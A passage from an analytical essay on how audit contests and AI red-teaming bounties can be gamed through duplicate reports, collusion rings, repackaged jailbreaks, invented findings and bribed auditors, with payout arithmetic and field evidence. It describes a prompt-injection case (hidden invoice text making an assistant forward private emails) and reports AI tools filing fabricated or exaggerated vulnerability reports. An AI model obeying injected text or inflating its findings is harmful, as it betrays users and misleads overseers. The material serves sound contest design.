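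In general, if a tester would honestly earn a share *s* of the pot, extra reports raise that share when the tester loses fewer points than *s* times the drop in the contest's total points. In this example, the tester loses 0.083 points and the total falls by 0.25, so anyone with an honest share above a third gains by cheating.

Shrinking the reward even faster does not fix this. As *a* approaches zero, the cutoff in the example rises only to a half, so a contestant who earns more than half the pot can gain at any value of *a*. In a contest with a hundred entrants, few individuals will hold a third of the pot, but members of a ring who pool their income can combine their shares. Five strong contestants with 8% each have 40% together.

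A unique finding is still safe, because the finder bears the whole loss. For someone to gain, *s* would have to exceed 1.

CodeHawks gives a worked example of a contest with a $30,000 pot and three auditors, in which auditor B earns about $12,660. All three auditors report one of the high-severity faults. If B reported that fault twice, B's pay would rise to about $13,840, while A would lose about $510 and C about $670, or 12% of C's pay. If B instead duplicated the high-severity fault that only B found, B would lose about $530.

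Contestants who did not report the duplicated fault also gain, because their points become more valuable, so they have little financial reason to complain about suspicious copies. Honest contestants who did report it lose money, but they may not know that some of their rivals are the same person.

### Rings and false accounts

The payouts are the same for a ring of real people as for one person with several accounts, but the ring's members have to trust one another. Suppose a contestant finds a fault that an outsider has also found, and tells a friend, who files it too. At *a* = 0.85, the two friends together earn 0.482 points, compared with the 0.425 the contestant would have earned without the friend's report. But each friend receives only 0.241, so the contestant loses unless the friend pays some of it back. To split the gain evenly, the friend must hand over the value of 0.213 points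 and keep 0.028.

The friend could keep everything. By the loyalty formula given earlier, with *D* = 0.241, *C* = 0.028 and *N* = 0, the friend has a reason to pay only if the discount factor is at least 0.88. That corresponds to an average of about 8.5 contests, if the same person makes the discovery each time.

Trading findings works better than paying for them. If each friend has a fault that one outsider has also found, they can swap, and each earns 0.482 points instead of 0.425. One of them could still earn 0.666 points by taking the other's fault and giving nothing in return. The threshold falls to 0.76, or about four contests.

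Colluders lose money by swapping unique findings. Two people with one unique finding each earn 1 point each. If they swap, so that both report both findings, each finding is worth 0.85 in total and each person earns 0.85. If everyone else in the contest holds 8 points, the pair's share of the pot falls from 20% to 17.5%. A sensible ring would therefore share common findings among its members but have only one member report each rare finding.

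Such a ring would even gain by hiding the fact that two members had found the same fault independently. If nobody else has found it, the two together earn 0.85 points by both reporting it, but 1 point by reporting it once and sharing the reward. With only one report, the buyer loses the confirmation that a second would have given. The number of reports becomes unreliable, because rings inflate it for common faults and reduce it for rare ones.

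Bonuses can change this calculation. Code4rena reserved 10% of the pool for high- and medium-severity findings for the participant with the most valid ones, and a finding counted in full even if others had also reported it. Two friends who gave up 2.5% of the pool by swapping unique findings would have gained much more than they lost if the swap won one of them a bonus that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

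Identity checks work much better against false accounts than against rings of real people. Cantina verifies contestants' identities before paying them, which makes it much harder for one person to use six accounts but doesn't hinder six friends who collude. Drastic Watermelon lists other practical obstacles, including IP addresses, browser traces, submission timing and similar writing styles, and concludes that contests remain robust mainly because large-scale cheating is so much trouble. Cheating has probably become somewhat easier since 2025, because an AI agent can write up one fault in six different styles. Organisers can also look for groups of accounts whose findings overlap more than chance would explain, though the findings of strong, honest testers overlap too.

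### What live judging gives away

Uncertainty about whether anyone else has found a fault is a major deterrent to duplicate reports. *Live judging*, in which judges sort reports while the contest is still running, removes much of that uncertainty. Cantina labels findings as duplicates during the competition. Code4rena also introduced live judging, according to *Code4rena will run audit contests for free* by Luna Tong of Zellic, the company that owned Code4rena.

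Drastic Watermelon describes how a cheat could use the labels. The cheat reports each finding once from a main account, then files it again from other accounts before the deadline only if a judge marks it as a duplicate. In one example, a high-severity fault has three reports, and the cheat's single report is worth 2.7 points at *a* = 0.9. Filing two more raises the cheat's total to 3.936 points, a gain of 46%.

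This removes the risk, at least in points. At *a* = 0.85, a second report gains points if at least one other person has found the fault, no matter how many have. The cheat therefore only needs to be told that a report is a duplicate, and doesn't need an exact count.

Judging during the contest still lets developers start fixing faults sooner and gives contestants feedback. Code4rena's *Rolling triage* describes a compromise in which submissions opened and closed weekly. When a new round opened, the platform showed everyone the faults already identified and stopped paying for them, so contestants learned what others had reported only when it was too late to profit from a duplicate. In a two-week contest, 30% of the pool for high- and medium-severity findings went to the first week and 70% to the second, so that people had some reason to report early.

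The *Ethereum Fusaka Audit Competition*, a contest with a prize fund of up to $2 million, accepted duplicate reports of a fault only until the fix became public. Valid reports also counted double in the first week and one and a half times in the second, so a cheat who waited for information would lose some of the reward. Keeping all submissions and verdicts sealed until the deadline would stop the leak more completely, but it would delay fixes.

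### Paying only the first reporter

Software bounties usually avoid the formula by using the first-reporter rule, and AI developers use it too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first *universal jailbreak*, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of the programme's biological safety questions. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) later made the programme ongoing and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

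A duplicate earns nothing under this rule, so participants gain nothing by filing a fault twice, however many other participants have found it. Unlike in a shared pot, the reward for one fault doesn't depend on what happens to the other faults.

Paying only the first reporter gives honest testers more on average than a shared pot does. If two people find a fault worth 1 point and are equally likely to report it first, each earns an average of 0.5 points, compared with 0.425 from a shared pot at *a* = 0.85. With five finders, the averages are 0.2 and 0.104. But four of the five get nothing for that fault, and testers who can't afford long unpaid stretches may leave.

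The larger drawback is that a tester who takes time to understand a fault or improve the evidence may lose the whole reward to someone who files a rough version an hour earlier. The rule also makes it more tempting to disguise a copy as a new fault, since a report the organiser recognises as a duplicate earns nothing.

Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, reach a similar rule for a different kind of contest, in which people or AI agents take turns improving a public score. They replayed one track of a recent challenge under its published prize schedule. The winner of one period would have taken both first and second prize by submitting their improvements under two names, earning $9,600 instead of $6,000. Zanolini and Le propose paying for each improvement according to how far it raises the best score, at prices set in advance. Participants would then gain nothing from using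 extra identities, provided the scores are exact.

If that rule were applied to a list of known faults, it would pay for what each report adds to the list. A second report of the same fault adds little except confirmation, so it would earn nothing, as under the first-reporter rule. The analogy is imperfect because the second report is informative to a buyer who wants to know how easily people find the fault.

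Charging a fee for each submission can also discourage duplicates. Immunefi charges researchers for every report they file, mainly to reduce spam. A fee would discourage a duplicate only if it exceeded the expected gain, which was nearly $1,200 in the CodeHawks example. A fee that high would drive away many honest testers.

### A shared pot for jailbreaks

AI red-teaming contests have used formulas that do less to deter duplicate reports than those in smart-contract contests. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* ran in March and April 2025, offered $171,800 in prizes, and was sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants tried to make AI agents misbehave, and each success counted as a "break". The contest divided each of three $15,000 pots in proportion to participants' number of breaks, with no reduction for duplicates.

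In the organisers' example, 3,000 breaks share a pot and each is worth $5. A participant with 30 breaks would earn $150, or about $297 in total if they submitted the same 30 again from a second account. Even a break that nobody else had found was worth duplicating, which is never true under the audit-contest formula. The first 50 new users to score a break also received $100 each, which made a new account valuable in itself.

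Gray Swan relied on rules to prevent this. It banned multiple registrations and automated tools, and it prohibited participants from sharing breaks until 30 days after the event. It also paid only users who had earned at least $100, which would stop someone from spreading a few breaks over many accounts.

Organisers have a practical reason to leave duplicates out of the formula. Audit contests treat reports as duplicates if they share an underlying cause, but this test is hard to apply to jailbreaks because often no one can say whether two differently worded ones exploit the same weakness in a model. An organiser who counts breaks per user, model and target behaviour avoids having to decide, but pays in full for every copy.

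## Passing off old findings as new

A cheat gains by making an old finding look new under both the first-reporter rule and novelty-weighted pay. How easy this is depends on how the organiser defines "new".

Suppose a tester reports that instructions a stranger hid in an invoice made a company's AI assistant forward private emails. If another report describes the same result from instructions hidden in a Portuguese recipe, it has *new wording*. If the hidden instructions make the assistant delete files instead, the report has *new behaviour*. In all three reports, the weakness is that the assistant doesn't separate its owner's instructions from the text it reads. A report has a *new root cause* only if it reveals a different weakness. A missing password check that lets anyone read the emails directly would count, even though leaked emails are an old result.

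A developer who wants to repair the system mostly needs new root causes. New behaviour helps show how much damage a known weakness could do. New wording is usually the least useful, although a developer testing a filter may want plenty of it.

Nobody appears to have documented a ring repackaging old findings as new in AI evaluation. The reasons to worry about one are the payment rules, one experiment on novelty pay, and evidence of individual abuse in software bounties.

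### How a novelty score works

Organisers who automate the judgement usually measure something close to wording. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual novelty score is the distance between a new finding's embedding and the nearest earlier one. RedNet's *How It Works* describes a red-teaming market on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network, that calculates novelty as 1 minus the highest similarity to any earlier prompt, so a near-copy scores close to 0.

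Take an organiser who pays $1,000 × harm × novelty, and give every version of the hidden-text fault a harm score of 0.8. Each version has a similarity of 0.40 to the nearest finding already on the list. The later versions resemble the first one somewhat more than that, so their scores are lower:

| Report of the same fault | Highest similarity to an earlier report | Novelty | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
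| Hidden text in an English invoice | 0.40 | 0.60 | $480 |
| Hidden text in a Portuguese recipe | 0.55 | 0.45 | $360 |
| Hidden text in a comment in computer code | 0.50 | 0.50 | $400 |

Someone who files all three reports earns $1,240 for the same discovery that earns an honest tester, who files once, $480. Suppose another tester also uses an invoice but finds a different weakness, and the write-up has a similarity of 0.90 to the first report. That tester earns $80, although theirs is the only later report that gives the developer something new to repair.

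A better embedding model would place translations closer together, but the distance between two texts cannot show whether one fix would stop both attacks. An organiser can get closer to measuring behaviour by scoring the novelty of the model's reply instead of the tester's prompt. But a tester with one trick for making a chatbot abusive could then use it to get abuse about politicians and later about footballers, and the change of topic would raise the score.

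The score also depends on which findings are on the organiser's list. An organiser can add public attack libraries before a contest starts, but a finding another company bought privately will still look new. If the fault also affects this developer's model, the report may well be worth buying again.

### Does paying for novelty work?

In *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) report two online experiments on novelty pay. They recruited 521 US residents in April 2025 and 554 in July. Each participant had three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small language model, and tried to make it produce harassing replies. OpenAI software scored each reply for harassment from 0 to 1, and an embedding comparison scored it for novelty.

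Everyone received a fixed payment plus a bonus. In the control group, the bonus was a set amount multiplied by the harassment score. In the treatment group, the researchers also multiplied it by the novelty score, which ran from 0 to 1 in April and from 1 to 2 in July. For an equally harassing reply, the treatment group therefore earned no more than the control group in April and no less in July. Only the treatment group saw the novelty scores.

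Rehse and colleagues measured success as harassment times novelty, taking the best reply from each chat and averaging these for each participant. They predicted that paying for novelty would raise this average, but the control group did better in both experiments, with p-values of 0.025 in April and 0.037 in July. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the pay rule made no difference. Both p-values come from one-sided tests in the direction opposite to the prediction. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, so the evidence that novelty pay backfired is moderate. The group paid for novelty was significantly worse at getting harassing replies, and its best replies were only slightly more novel.

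Novelty pay looks better when only replies that passed a minimum harassment score are counted. The treatment group's replies were then significantly more novel on average, in both experiments and at every minimum the researchers tried. At some minimums, the group also had a higher combined score. But more of the treatment group's replies scored near zero, so a minimum probably removes more of its failures than of the control group's.

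The effect on variety is the most relevant to repackaging. People paid for novelty typed slightly more varied messages, but the chatbot's replies were not consistently more varied. This is consistent with novelty pay encouraging new wording more than new behaviour, although embeddings can't confirm that explanation.

The paper is an unfinished draft with placeholders for missing tables and analyses, and elsewhere it gives the number of participants as "over 200". It did not test collusion. Participants worked separately, typically for a little over half an hour, and average pay was £6.41 an hour in April and £9.79 in July, so they had no time to form a collusion ring and little financial reason to do so.

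The July payment rule would be risky in a market that paid for every report. With a minimum novelty score of 1, an exact copy would still earn the full harm bonus, which is $800 in the hidden-text example.

### What a ring adds

An organiser who receives all three versions of the hidden-text fault from one account will probably ask whether they are the same fault. Three ring members can avoid that question by filing one version each. The reports then look like independent discoveries, and the buyer may wrongly conclude that the fault is easy to find.

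Members of this scheme have little reason to betray one another. Suppose the organiser prices each report separately but pays each account only once per fault. Three members each find a fault, file it, and give each partner one rewording to file. Each member earns $480 for their own fault and an average of $760 for their partners' two faults, for a total of $1,240. A member who files the partners' rewordings but shares none also earns $1,240, because the organiser would not pay that member again for the fault they had already filed.

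In the loyalty formula given earlier, *D* therefore equals *C* and the threshold is zero, so the ring can last even if its members never expect to meet again. Unlike in a shared pot, the main risk of sharing a finding is that a careless partner might get both people caught.

Members of a ring can also agree on who searches which areas. Rehse and colleagues point out that testers learn little from a novelty score about which areas nobody has searched. They also suspect that participants had similar ideas about what would count as novel, which may have led them to search the same areas. A ring that pools its notes can avoid this overlap, which would benefit the buyer if members reported everything they found.

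The buyer loses when a ring finds a broad weakness and sells it in pieces. A fault that affects an assistant in every language earns one reward if reported as a general fault, but several if one member reports it only in Polish, another only in Portuguese and a third only in Thai. The developer might then repair it one language at a time without learning how far it extends.

Timing matters because novelty scores tend to fall as the list of earlier findings grows. RedNet updates its list only at the end of each round, which lasts about an hour, so rewordings filed in the same round don't lower one another's scores when software compares them with that list. In the example, all three would score 0.60 and earn $1,440 in total. RedNet also mentions a check for the same attack arriving from several accounts, but publishes no results showing how well it works.

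Alternatively, members could hold back the rewordings until the developer has fixed the first version. If the fix is narrow, each rewording still works on the repaired system and so looks like a new fault. A lone tester can do this too, but risks losing the reward to a rival who files in the meantime. Members of a ring face that risk only from outsiders.

Reports that arrive just after a fix are not suspicious in themselves. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, receive such reports whenever they announce a batch of security fixes. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, researchers with AI tools immediately start looking for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes.

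A friendly validator can help a tester pass off an old finding by calling a variant of it new. In the example, that verdict on the Portuguese recipe is worth $360, which the tester and validator could split. The organiser would struggle to prove that the verdict was dishonest, since honest validators can disagree about whether two attacks exploit the same weakness. Nobody can bribe an automated score, but a tester with the same embedding model and a copy of the list can calculate a report's score before filing it.

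### Manufactured findings

Unlike a repackaged finding, which concerns a real fault, a *manufactured finding* describes a fault that doesn't exist or one that the tester created. Making one up became much easier once AI could write a convincing technical report, and several software bounties changed their rules or stopped paying in 2026.

The curl project paid bug bounties from April 2019 until 31 January 2026, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives" to find and invent problems in bad faith. The bounty paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. LWN reported that Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, thought these amounts explained why everyone who submitted a report claimed the flaw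 was critical.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, described a sharp increase in reports that showed no real security impact. It now requires a working demonstration of the attack and rewards minor improvements with branded merchandise instead of cash. GitHub had both a public and a private bounty scheme by July 2026 (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

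Google went further on 1 October 2026 and stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google as saying that the "vast majority" of a rising number of automated submissions were invalid. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. The freeze doesn't apply to reports filed before October, and researchers can still submit some findings to Google's other programmes.

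False AI reports to curl had practically disappeared since the spring, but by then its maintainers were struggling with hundreds of mostly accurate reports, all written with some help from AI. Curl had stopped paying for reports and Google had not, which fits the idea that money attracts false reports. But AI models also improved during those months, and the two organisations receive reports about different software, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of money.

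AI tools also produce exaggerated reports when no bounty is on offer. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source software for security flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at the project's request. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so the suggested patch would have created the weakness described in the report. An organiser who receives an exaggerated report therefore can't assume that the tester is lying.

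The same caution applies to duplicate reports, which researchers with similar AI tools can produce by coincidence. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says that curl's maintainers can now easily get very detailed duplicates, and etn.se's *New problem* describes reports of the exact same flaw arriving several days in a row.

Deliberate fraud does happen, though. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* describes a report so vivid that the company's engineers spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce the fault before discovering that the whole report was fabricated.

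In September 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike described a self-declared bug bounty hunter who seems to have broken into companies to have something to report (summarised in The Hacker News' *Claimed Bug Bounty Hunter Likely Used LLM to Build PhantomRaven npm Stealer*, 2026). The operator published malicious software packages that stole passwords and other secrets from developers' machines. After compromising a target's machine with one of these packages, the operator claimed in August 2025 to have found a serious vulnerability there.

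The operator claims to have collected bounties from at least nine organisations. CrowdStrike found none of the stolen information for sale and concluded that the operator probably used it only to find bounty opportunities. The operator had at least two accounts for publishing packages and used several other names, but CrowdStrike treats them all as one actor.

These cases show individual abuse, and often only carelessness. None of the accounts of curl, GitHub, Google or CrowdStrike's bounty hunter describes competitors agreeing to cheat. But the cases show that bounties can attract people willing to deceive the organiser, and a collusion ring would need such people.

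Sophos recommends automatically replaying each claimed attack on a clean copy of the product before a person reads the report. This would catch most invented attacks and faults that exist only because the tester tampered with a particular machine. It would not catch a tester who planted harmful text in public training data and later reported the resulting behaviour, because by then the fault would be real.

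### Paying for the fault instead of the report

Replaying an attack doesn't catch repackaged findings, because they still work. To stop repackaging, the organiser can group reports by root cause and pay one reward for each group. In the hidden-text example, the three versions would then share $480 instead of earning $1,240.

Grouping matters more now that AI makes it easy to turn one flaw into many reports. Sophos reports that Michael Skelton of Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, has seen hackers find a single way around an access check and use AI to apply it across a customer's systems. If each affected site earned a separate reward, the customer could pay dozens of times for one mistake.

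Wide groups also create a problem if later reports earn nothing, because participants then have no financial reason to show that a known fault affects other languages or products. An organiser could make one smaller payment for evidence that a fault is broader than first reported, however many languages or products the evidence adds. A ring would then gain less by reporting a general fault as several narrow ones.

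Validators can group reports using Code4rena's one-fix test. After the developer repairs the fault in the first report, validators replay every open attack. If the Portuguese recipe and the code comment stop working too, they belong in the same group as the first report. Validators don't need to understand the model's internals to run this test, and a ring can't change the result by rewriting its reports.

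The result depends on the quality of the fix. A filter that blocks only the exact wording of the invoice leaves the other versions working, so one fault looks like three. A fix that makes the model refuse to read any document blocks all three versions, but also many unrelated attacks. Validators should check that ordinary requests still work and that unrelated faults remain. They also need to know who chose the fix, because a developer that pays for each group saves money by choosing a fix broad enough to merge groups.

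A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so the test can give a wrong result by chance. An attack that normally works half the time has about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row. For an attack that works a fifth of the time, the chance is 33%, and validators would need 14 replays to bring it below 5%. With too few replays, an honest tester could lose the reward for a separate finding that works only some of the time.

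Requiring a minimum severity is simpler and reduces trivial reports. GitHub's merchandise rule comes close to such a requirement, and curl has gradually raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. The ZEW results also suggest combining novelty pay with a minimum level of harm. But a minimum does little to stop repackaging, because all three versions of the hidden-text fault have a harm score of 0.8 and would pass. It also gives testers another reason to exaggerate severity, so someone else has to assign the score.

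A minimum novelty score would be worse. With a cutoff of 0.5, the invoice and the code comment would still earn money, while the separate weakness with a novelty score of 0.10 would earn nothing.

Grouping findings by root cause is difficult because faults in AI models often have no single identifiable cause. A programmer can point to the line of code where a password check is missing, whereas a model's willingness to give dangerous advice may come from patterns spread across billions of numbers. Further training changes many of those numbers at once. Two jailbreaks might also share part of a cause, so neither "same fault" nor "different fault" would describe them accurately.

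The objection is weaker for the software around a model. An AI agent may leak emails because nobody limited what it could send. Developers can find and fix that in much the same way as any other software fault. OpenAI's and Google's public bounties mostly cover faults like this.

For jailbreaks, the organiser can treat overlap as a matter of degree. Suppose an attack succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts before the developer fixes an earlier finding, and in 20 of 100 afterwards. The fix removed three quarters of the attack's success, so the organiser could pay a quarter of the usual reward. Validators would have to repeat the measurement with different fixes, because the fraction might depend on the fix. This method requires no theory of what went wrong inside the model, but it is slow, so testers would have to wait for their money.

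An organiser can avoid some of this work by paying for general attacks, as OpenAI does with its bounty for a universal jailbreak. Someone who finds one would give up that reward by submitting it as several separate jailbreaks.

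## Keeping findings out of the report

Duplicate and repackaged findings at least leave extra reports for an organiser to examine. *Suppression* means withholding or softening a finding that should have gone into the report. It leaves nothing to examine, because a report with a fault missing looks just like a report on a safe system. Suppression takes three main forms:

- A developer pays an auditor to stay silent about a fault.
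- Red-teamers hold a fault back because they expect a later round to pay more for it.
- An auditor softens a report to win the next contract, although nobody has asked for this.

A developer that buys silence deceives the customers and regulators who rely on the report. When red-teamers hold a fault back, the developer is a victim too. An auditor who softens a report without a deal does not meet the definition of collusion, which requires coordination, but misleads readers just as badly. Softening of this kind has the best evidence, though that evidence comes from pollution audits and vehicle inspections. Nobody appears to have documented a case of bought silence, or of red-teamers holding faults back, in AI evaluation.

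### Tirole's model

Economists usually analyse bought silence with a model from Jean Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), which became a journal article in 1986. In the model, an organisation has three levels. An *agent* does the work. A *principal* wants it done well but cannot see how hard the agent tries. A *supervisor* sees some evidence of the agent's effort and reports to the principal.

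In Tirole's example, a factory worker makes parts, an engineer checks a sample and reports how many are faulty, and the owner sees only that the parts have arrived. In an AI audit, the developer is the agent, the auditor is the supervisor, and the regulator or customer who reads the report is the principal.

If the owner can see every payment, a fixed wage keeps the engineer honest, because the engineer gains nothing by lying, and the owner can base the worker's pay on the engineer's report. A fixed wage gives no protection if the worker can secretly reward the engineer for lying, because the engineer keeps the same wage either way. Tirole shows that when the owner has no other information about quality, the engineer is then useless, so the owner would not hire one. The owner can do better if something that reflects the true quality can be observed later, because the engineer's pay can then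 depend on it.

The secret reward is seldom cash, because cash is too easy to use as evidence. Defence contractors, for example, give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with, and can say they hired them for their talent. Such deals are mostly unspoken, and the two sides keep to them because they expect to deal with each other again. Tirole therefore expects organisations to keep some of these relationships short, for instance by rotating supervisors or using outside consultants.

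### How large a reward prevents a bribe

Suppose an organiser pays a reward *R* to an auditor who reports a fault, and the auditor's silence would be worth *B* to the developer. A bribe is worth less to the auditor than it costs the developer, because the developer may have to disguise it as a consulting contract and the auditor risks exposure by accepting it. Let λ be the share of the bribe's value that remains after these costs and risks.

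The developer will pay at most *B*, so silence is worth at most λ*B* to the auditor. No bribe can succeed if

*R* ≥ λ*B*.

If *B* is $1 million and λ is 0.5, the reward must be at least $500,000. If the reward were $400,000, the developer could pay the auditor $900,000 for silence. The auditor would value this payment at $450,000, which is $50,000 more than the reward, and the developer would gain $100,000.

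*Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) traces this way of treating the cost of a bribe to a later Tirole paper (1992). It also finds that the cost depends on the stakes and on the colluders' attitudes to risk, so an organiser can't assume that a λ estimated from small bribes holds for large ones.

Suppose four testers have separately found the fault, and any one report would expose it. Each could collect *R* by reporting while the others stay silent, so the developer has to offer each of them at least *R*/λ. The four bribes cost 4*R*/λ in total, so buying silence is worthwhile only if *R* is below λ*B*/4. A reward of $125,000 is therefore enough to prevent bribery. If the organiser pays only the first tester to report, having four independent testers instead of one cuts the cost of preventing a bribe by three quarters.

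The saving disappears if the four negotiate as a ring. They would earn one reward of $125,000, or $31,250 each, by reporting the fault. If the developer offers them $600,000 to stay silent, they value the offer at $300,000, or $75,000 each, so all four prefer it to reporting. The organiser has to raise the reward back to $500,000 to outbid every such offer.

If the developer pays only after the fault has stayed hidden, one member could still report alone and take the whole $125,000. In the earlier loyalty formula, *D* is 125,000, *C* is 75,000 and *N* is 31,250, so the ring holds if the discount factor is at least 0.53. The developer can make betrayal less tempting by raising the bribe. At $1 million, each member's share is worth as much as the reward for reporting alone.

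The organiser could instead pay the full reward for every report of the fault. A ring of four would then earn $500,000 by reporting, which is the most a bribe could be worth to them.

| Who has found the fault | Which reports earn the reward | Reward needed | Total cost if everyone reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tester | The only one | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Four separate testers | The first | $125,000 | $125,000 |
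| A ring of four | The first | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| A ring of four | All four | $125,000 | $500,000 |

But paying for every report also lets one tester file the same finding under four names and collect four rewards, so this rule alone can't prevent both bribes and duplicates.

The condition matters most when someone other than the developer pays the reward and reads the reports. OpenAI pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak. At λ = 0.5, that reward would outbid a bribe only if silence were worth no more than $100,000. But OpenAI runs the bounty and receives the reports itself, so it doesn't need to bribe anyone to keep a fault from the public.

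### Paying an auditor not to look

A developer can also pay the auditor before the auditor has found anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover a supervisor who takes money to stop monitoring. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore such deals when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost.

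The reward must be higher when searching is costly. Suppose a proper search costs the auditor *c* and finds the fault with probability *q*. The auditor expects to earn *qR* − *c* by searching. If the developer is equally unsure what a search would find, it will pay at most *qB* to prevent one, which is worth λ*qB* to the auditor. The reward *R* therefore has to be at least λ*B* + *c*/*q*. A search that costs $20,000 and has a 10% chance of success raises the minimum reward from $500,000 to $700,000.

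An auditor who has agreed not to look for problems can truthfully report finding none. The auditor and the developer could arrange this by agreeing on a narrow scope, though a narrow scope may also have an innocent explanation, such as a small budget.

Large rewards for finding faults can also discourage auditors from improving their methods, even when no one offers bribes. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models a market of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies in which each company sees how good its auditor is before deciding how safely to behave. Good auditors deter unsafe behaviour, so they have little to catch. If their income depends mainly on catching it, they stop investing in better methods. Bova recommends paying auditors unless evidence shows that they missed something they should have found, which requires someone to check their work.

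### Waiting for a better-paid round

Red-teamers may withhold a fault even if the developer doesn't pay them to. For example, OpenAI doubled its $25,000 reward for a universal jailbreak. A red-teamer who foresaw the increase would have gained on average by waiting, as long as the jailbreak had more than a 50% chance of both still working and still being new.

Waiting is riskier when other testers know about the same fault. Suppose there is a 70% chance that no outsider reports the fault and no update removes it before the price rises. If three other testers also know about it, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it before then, the chance that it remains unreported and unfixed falls to 24%. Waiting is then worth about $12,000, so reporting at once is clearly better.

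If the four agree to wait, the chance goes back up to 70% and the fault is worth $35,000 to the group, or $8,750 each. Without an agreement, they would race to report it and earn an average of $6,250 each. But any member can break the agreement and take $25,000 immediately, so it holds only if the discount factor is at least 0.87. This ring is much more fragile than the one that took the developer's $600,000, because each member gains less by keeping the agreement and no one is paying them to keep quiet.

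A rising price also makes a ring harder to prove. Late reports from several testers on the same day are suspicious when waiting is against each tester's interest, but an announced increase gives each of them a reason to wait without coordinating. An organiser with good access logs could remove that reason by paying the old rate for any fault the tester had triggered before the increase.

### Leniency without a deal

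An auditor can have a strong reason to soften a report even if the developer has offered nothing in return. Suppose an unfavourable report would cut the auditor's chance of getting another contract from 90% to 50%, and that contract would bring $500,000 in profit. An unfavourable report would then cost the auditor $200,000 on average. If there is a 20% chance that a second team checks the work, softening the report is worthwhile unless a failed check would cost the auditor at least $1 million.

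Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a workshop at which the researcher and auditor Deb Raji listed a lack of protection against retaliation among the difficulties of AI auditing.

Competition among auditors can make leniency worse. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State. Drivers choose where to take the test, and most of the facilities also repair cars. A driver who gets a lenient pass may return for repairs and servicing worth thousands of dollars a year, and the paper compares that future business to the side payment in Tirole's model.

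Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. They became more lenient with each additional competitor, up to the sixth. New facilities, which had few regular customers, responded most strongly to competition, while those whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less. Competition also had a larger effect on cars whose results were easier to manipulate.

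The researchers did not assign competitors at random, so areas with more competitors might differ in other ways. But they found it very unlikely that differences between the vehicles explained the result, and the pattern among easily manipulated tests is hard to explain without leniency. Something similar may happen in finance, as Bennett and colleagues cite research showing that bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market.

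Adding auditors can make findings harder or easier to suppress, depending on who chooses the auditors. If a regulator sends four auditors to examine one system, the developer has to bribe all four. If the developer picks one auditor from four, it only needs to find the most lenient.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies can't choose their auditors. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire a private firm to audit them every year. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke its certificate for a false report.

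*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800. Some auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

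1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced *back-checks*, repeating 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks, and ranged from $700 to $1,050 per audit.

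The other plants kept the old system. The researchers also back-checked some of these plants near the end of the second year without warning the auditors, so they could compare both groups' reports with independent measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors mostly invented results just under the limit, perhaps because a very clean reading would have attracted attention.

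| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that back-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new system removed about 80% of the false passes. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest firms.

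Plants in the new system also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. The fall was mostly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Without a few extreme readings, the effect shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think that those readings were genuine. Plants had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator regularly punished serious violations and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study.

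The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because every plant in the new group got every part. Reported pollution rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

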